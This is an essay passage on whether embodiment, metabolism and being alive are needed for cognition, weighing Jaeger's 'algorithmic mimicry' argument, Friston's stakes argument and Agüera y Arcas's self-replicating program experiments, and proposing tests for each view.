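A model without g, or anything that plays the same role, should fail to predict both rhythms. If adding g fixes this, then the brain's algorithm includes a control signal, but the signal doesn't have to be chemical. Adam, Aimone and colleagues (2026) propose control of this kind, modelled on the brain's chemicals, for future AI.

The brain has many types of neuron, whereas the units in an artificial network are usually all alike. *A Diversity of Intrinsic Timescales Underlie Neural Computations* suggests that differences in receptors and connections cause some neurons to stay active longer than others. If activity fades exponentially, a neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds keeps less than 1% of it after 50 milliseconds, while one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds keeps 61%. In 2021 Nicolas Perez-Nieves and colleagues tested whether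 this variety is useful by training networks of simulated spiking neurons with either identical or varied time constants. Varied time constants helped considerably in tasks where timing matters, such as recognising spoken words, but much less with still images. This variety therefore seems to change how well a network computes some things, although an engineer can provide it without copying any cells.

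A limit on energy, such as the roughly 20 watts a brain runs on, can affect what a system learns. Energy use still seems the clearest case of an implementation detail, since a sum has the same answer however much power it takes. In 2022 Abdullahi Ali and colleagues trained recurrent networks to keep their activity low while they received predictable sequences of handwritten digits. The networks developed separate units for predictions and for errors, as in predictive coding, although they were not explicitly trained to predict. This is evidence that two systems with the same task but different energy limits can learn different algorithms.

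### Models with and without a body

In 2026, Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building foundation models of human or mouse brains. These large networks are trained on brain data, and their developers expect the predictions to keep improving as the data grow. On 11 November, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published an exchange about these models between Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist who writes about AI. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), they debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires modelling the body.

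Brunton had already argued for the importance of the body in *Breaking the jar*, a co-written essay in The Transmitter. One of its examples is a video of a dead trout that wriggles in a current and then surges upstream towards a rock. Swirls of water coming off the rock bend the trout's flexible body in a way that drives it forwards, so the movement needs no brain. A network could learn to make a simulated fish swim by computing every bend of its body, while a living trout's brain might rely on the water for much of this. Both fish would swim equally well by different mechanisms.

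The brain controls muscles, but researchers usually track the positions of knees and elbows on video. Muscle forces move the body, which changes what the senses pick up next. A fly's nerve cord can produce a walking rhythm without any feedback, but the fly needs feedback from its legs to recover when it stumbles. Researchers now have wiring diagrams of a fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and can connect models based on them to a simulated body. In *The embodied brain*, Wang-Chen (2026) recommends studying animals alongside simulated twins of this kind.

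A defender of foundation models can reply that recordings from a moving animal already contain the body's influence, so a network trained on enough of them should learn whatever it needs about the body. Researchers can also experiment on the model much more freely than on an animal. More generally, *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) credits advances in AI with helping to provide better tools and models for understanding the brain. But good predictions might not lead to understanding even if the model included a body. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* compares the models with Newton's laws, which are short enough that you can use them to explain to a child why pulling in your arms makes you spin faster on a chair. A model with a huge number of parameters may have no such short description.

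An experiment could help decide whether the body needs its own model. Researchers could attach a small weight to a mouse's leg and compare how well two models predict the mouse's brain activity, one trained only on brain recordings and the other also containing a simulated leg. If neither had been trained on data from weighted legs, the model with the body should do better, since it can calculate that the leg will swing more slowly. If both did equally well, the body would matter less for explaining brain activity than Brunton thinks.

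The trout's body is part of the mechanism of swimming, but this doesn't show that a body is part of the mechanism of reasoning. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza studied five people born with missing or severely shortened arms, who recognised and interpreted other people's hand movements as well as anyone else did. Some theories say that we understand a movement by simulating how we would make it ourselves, but this result suggests that we don't need matching limbs to understand it. The result doesn't rule out the need for a body, because the five had spent their lives moving around and handling things in other ways.

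*ISEED*, a paper about humanoid robots, notes that developers of robot models design much of the models' knowledge to be reusable in different bodies. It treats this as a weakness, because an animal's knowledge develops together with one particular body. But if a model trained on many bodies can quickly learn to control a new one, at least some of what a body teaches can be separated from that body, whereas having to start again with every new body would support the view that knowledge and body are inseparable.

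### Self-maintenance and relevance

A more fundamental objection is that a robot, even one with an excellent body, isn't alive. In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from everything else because they continually produce themselves, a process they called autopoiesis. A cell uses food to make enzymes, membranes and other parts. The enzymes make further reactions possible, including those that replace worn-out enzymes, and the membrane keeps the right chemicals inside. Every process depends on others in the cell, and the cell dies if they stop. A computer program doesn't make the chips it runs on, just as a candle flame keeps itself going for a while but doesn't make its wick.

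In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) identifies three differences between organisms and algorithms. Organisms produce themselves and so have a goal of their own, to stay alive, whereas people give algorithms their goals. An organism's code is inseparable from its physical parts, but engineers design computers so that the same software can run on different hardware. Organisms also live in a "large world" of vague and unexpected problems, while algorithms operate in a "small world" where somebody has already defined everything. Jaeger concludes that algorithms can only mimic agency and that artificial general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come from them.

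Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, develop the contrast between large and small worlds. The rules of crosswords don't mention smoke, but a person who smells smoke while doing one immediately drops the puzzle, because they recognise what matters. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm could do this in general. An algorithm that searches for relevant features needs a list of features to search, and the world doesn't come with one. A second algorithm could draw up the list, but it would need its own guide to where to look, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't solve the problem, because choosing the right rule requires first recognising what kind of situation you are in.

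On their account, organisms escape this regress because they can die. Some things are good or bad for them, and this gives them a basis for picking out what matters. Even a bacterium does this when it swims towards sugar and away from a toxin.

The bacterium, however, is a problem for the argument. Jaeger and colleagues say it has no intentions or awareness, and its responses are habits produced by trial and error over countless generations. If so, evolution ended the regress by eliminating the bacteria that responded to the wrong things. Training could do the same for a network by changing the weights that respond to the wrong things. Jaeger and colleagues can answer that survival is the bacterium's own goal, whereas the engineer chose the network's loss. That is a real difference in where the goal came from, but it doesn't show that a trained network can't pick out what matters.

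They also draw an analogy with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. If we can't completely formalise mathematics, they ask, why should we expect to formalise the world? Perhaps we shouldn't, but Gödel's theorem doesn't show that living things can do what algorithms can't. Even if nobody can fully formalise the world, organisms and machines could both cope with it by using imperfect procedures that usually work.

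Another part of their case comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no computer model can completely capture a system whose parts all produce one another. This is disputed too. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the circular organisation Rosen described in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for computations. If they were right, circularity alone does not prevent an algorithm from completely capturing a living system.

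### Which step needs metabolism

Functionalists think that what makes a process cognitive is what it does, not what it consists of, so they ask at which step being alive makes a difference. A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds sugar roughly as follows:

1. Its receptors measure how much sugar is nearby.
2. It compares this with the level a few seconds earlier.
3. If the level has risen, it tends to swim straight on. If not, it is more likely to tumble and set off in a new direction.

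A toy robot with a light sensor could follow the same steps to find a lamp. Metabolism supplies the bacterium with energy and parts and explains why finding sugar is good for it, but none of the three steps seems to require metabolism.

Metabolism helps guide the behaviour of some bacteria, which respond to how well their metabolism is running instead of to a particular chemical. This could help them find a food that their ancestors never met. It is the best kind of evidence for a link between life and cognition, because self-maintenance provides the information about what matters to the bacterium. But Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Ezequiel Di Paolo reproduced this behaviour in a computer simulation in 2010. A functionalist can argue that the bacterium needs a signal of how well it is doing, and that a battery gauge could give a robot a similar signal.

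It matters whether cognition is more like a storm or more like addition, because a simulated storm doesn't wet the computer, but a simulated adding machine really adds. Jaeger and colleagues note that "computation" originally meant a routine procedure a person carried out, such as a calculation. Even on their account, then, a machine that adds 36 and 48 by carrying digits reproduces something people do. But they deny that recognising what matters is a procedure of this kind.

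The neuroscientist Anil Seth's biological naturalism also ties the mind to life, but it is mainly a theory of consciousness. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so someone could accept the theory and still think that a machine can reason. One of his arguments does bear on cognition. Philosophers have long imagined replacing a brain's neurons one by one with silicon parts that do the same job. Seth points out that some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a perfect replacement might need a metabolism too. A functionalist would ask whether this firing affects what the brain computes. If it changes what an animal remembers or decides, a model that leaves out metabolism will make wrong predictions, though the model might only need to include the timing of the firing, not the waste.

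*The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine* (Prakash and Friston, 2026) emphasizes the importance of having something to lose. It calls a language model's software "immortal" because mistakes have no consequences for the software, which is therefore under no pressure to adapt. Friston's theory of active inference holds that brains act to test and improve their predictions. Unlike Jaeger, Prakash and Friston think that engineers could in principle build a machine that does this and has something to lose. Both work for AI companies, so they are not neutral about which methods should replace today's.

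Some of what they say about current systems is wrong. They write that language models have no world model, but Othello-GPT's internal board shows that a transformer can have one. A chatbot can also change its approach within a conversation when a user gets frustrated, though its weights stay the same. Their claim about stakes is more interesting because it can be tested. Researchers could train two copies of an agent on the same tasks and permanently remove some of one copy's memory or computing power whenever it made a serious mistake. If the vulnerable copy became better at noticing what matters in new situations, this would support the idea that stakes contribute to cognition. If the two performed equally well, stakes would explain why an animal cares about its problems but not how it solves them.

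Recent AI has made it harder to defend the view that algorithms are confined to a small world. In 2023 Jaeger listed using common sense, dealing with ambiguity, setting goals and creating new representations among the parts of general intelligence that AI can't handle, and wrote that a purely formal system contains no double meanings. Language models now routinely explain puns and resolve vague requests. The small network that learned modular addition came to represent numbers as angles without being given that representation. Agents trained by trial and error can work on a software project for hours, choosing intermediate goals, deciding which files matter and changing their plans when something fails.

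Jaeger could call all of this mimicry because people still set the overall task, but the word would then no longer describe a limit on what the system can do. If the claim is about ability, we can test it with problems whose cause lies outside the task as described. For example, an agent might have to find out why a program crashes every afternoon when the code is fine and the sun is overheating the server. Consistent failure on many new problems of this kind that people can solve would support Jaeger, while consistent success would show that an algorithm can recognise what matters without being alive. If the claim is only that the agent's goals are not its own, no result would count against it, and it would tell us little about whether the agent solves problems as we do.

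### Self-replicating programs

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, rejects the contrast between life and computation. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build a copy of itself: a tape of instructions, a part that builds whatever the tape describes, and a part that copies the tape. Biologists later found that cells have all three. DNA is the tape, ribosomes build proteins from its instructions, and enzymes copy it. Agüera y Arcas concludes that life was computational from the start.

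In 2024 Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reported an experiment on how such a system could begin. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes counted as instructions, so an average program contained

64 × 10 / 256 = 2.5

instructions and did almost nothing. The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result, which could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. Nothing rewarded a program for copying itself. In many runs, self-copying programs nevertheless appeared and took over the soup, even when the researchers switched off random mutations. In one very simple programming language, however, no such programs appeared, although the researchers could write one by hand.

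The experiment is good evidence that something like a purpose can arise without a programmer who intends it. A program in the soup copies itself because earlier programs that copied themselves became common, which is much the same reason a bacterium swims towards sugar. But copying themselves is less than producing themselves, because the programs did not make the interpreter that ran them, the memory that held them or the electricity that powered both. In Jaeger's terms, they still exist in a small world that somebody else built and maintains.

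A harder version of the experiment would make the interpreter wear out unless the programs repaired it. If programs that did so emerged from random code and began to seek out the materials they needed, it would be hard to maintain that only organisms can have goals of their own. If long runs in many languages never produced anything beyond copying, Jaeger's distinction would look stronger. Finding a process in cells that no computer could approximate, however much time and memory it had, would seriously weaken the broader claim that life is computation, but nobody has found one so far.
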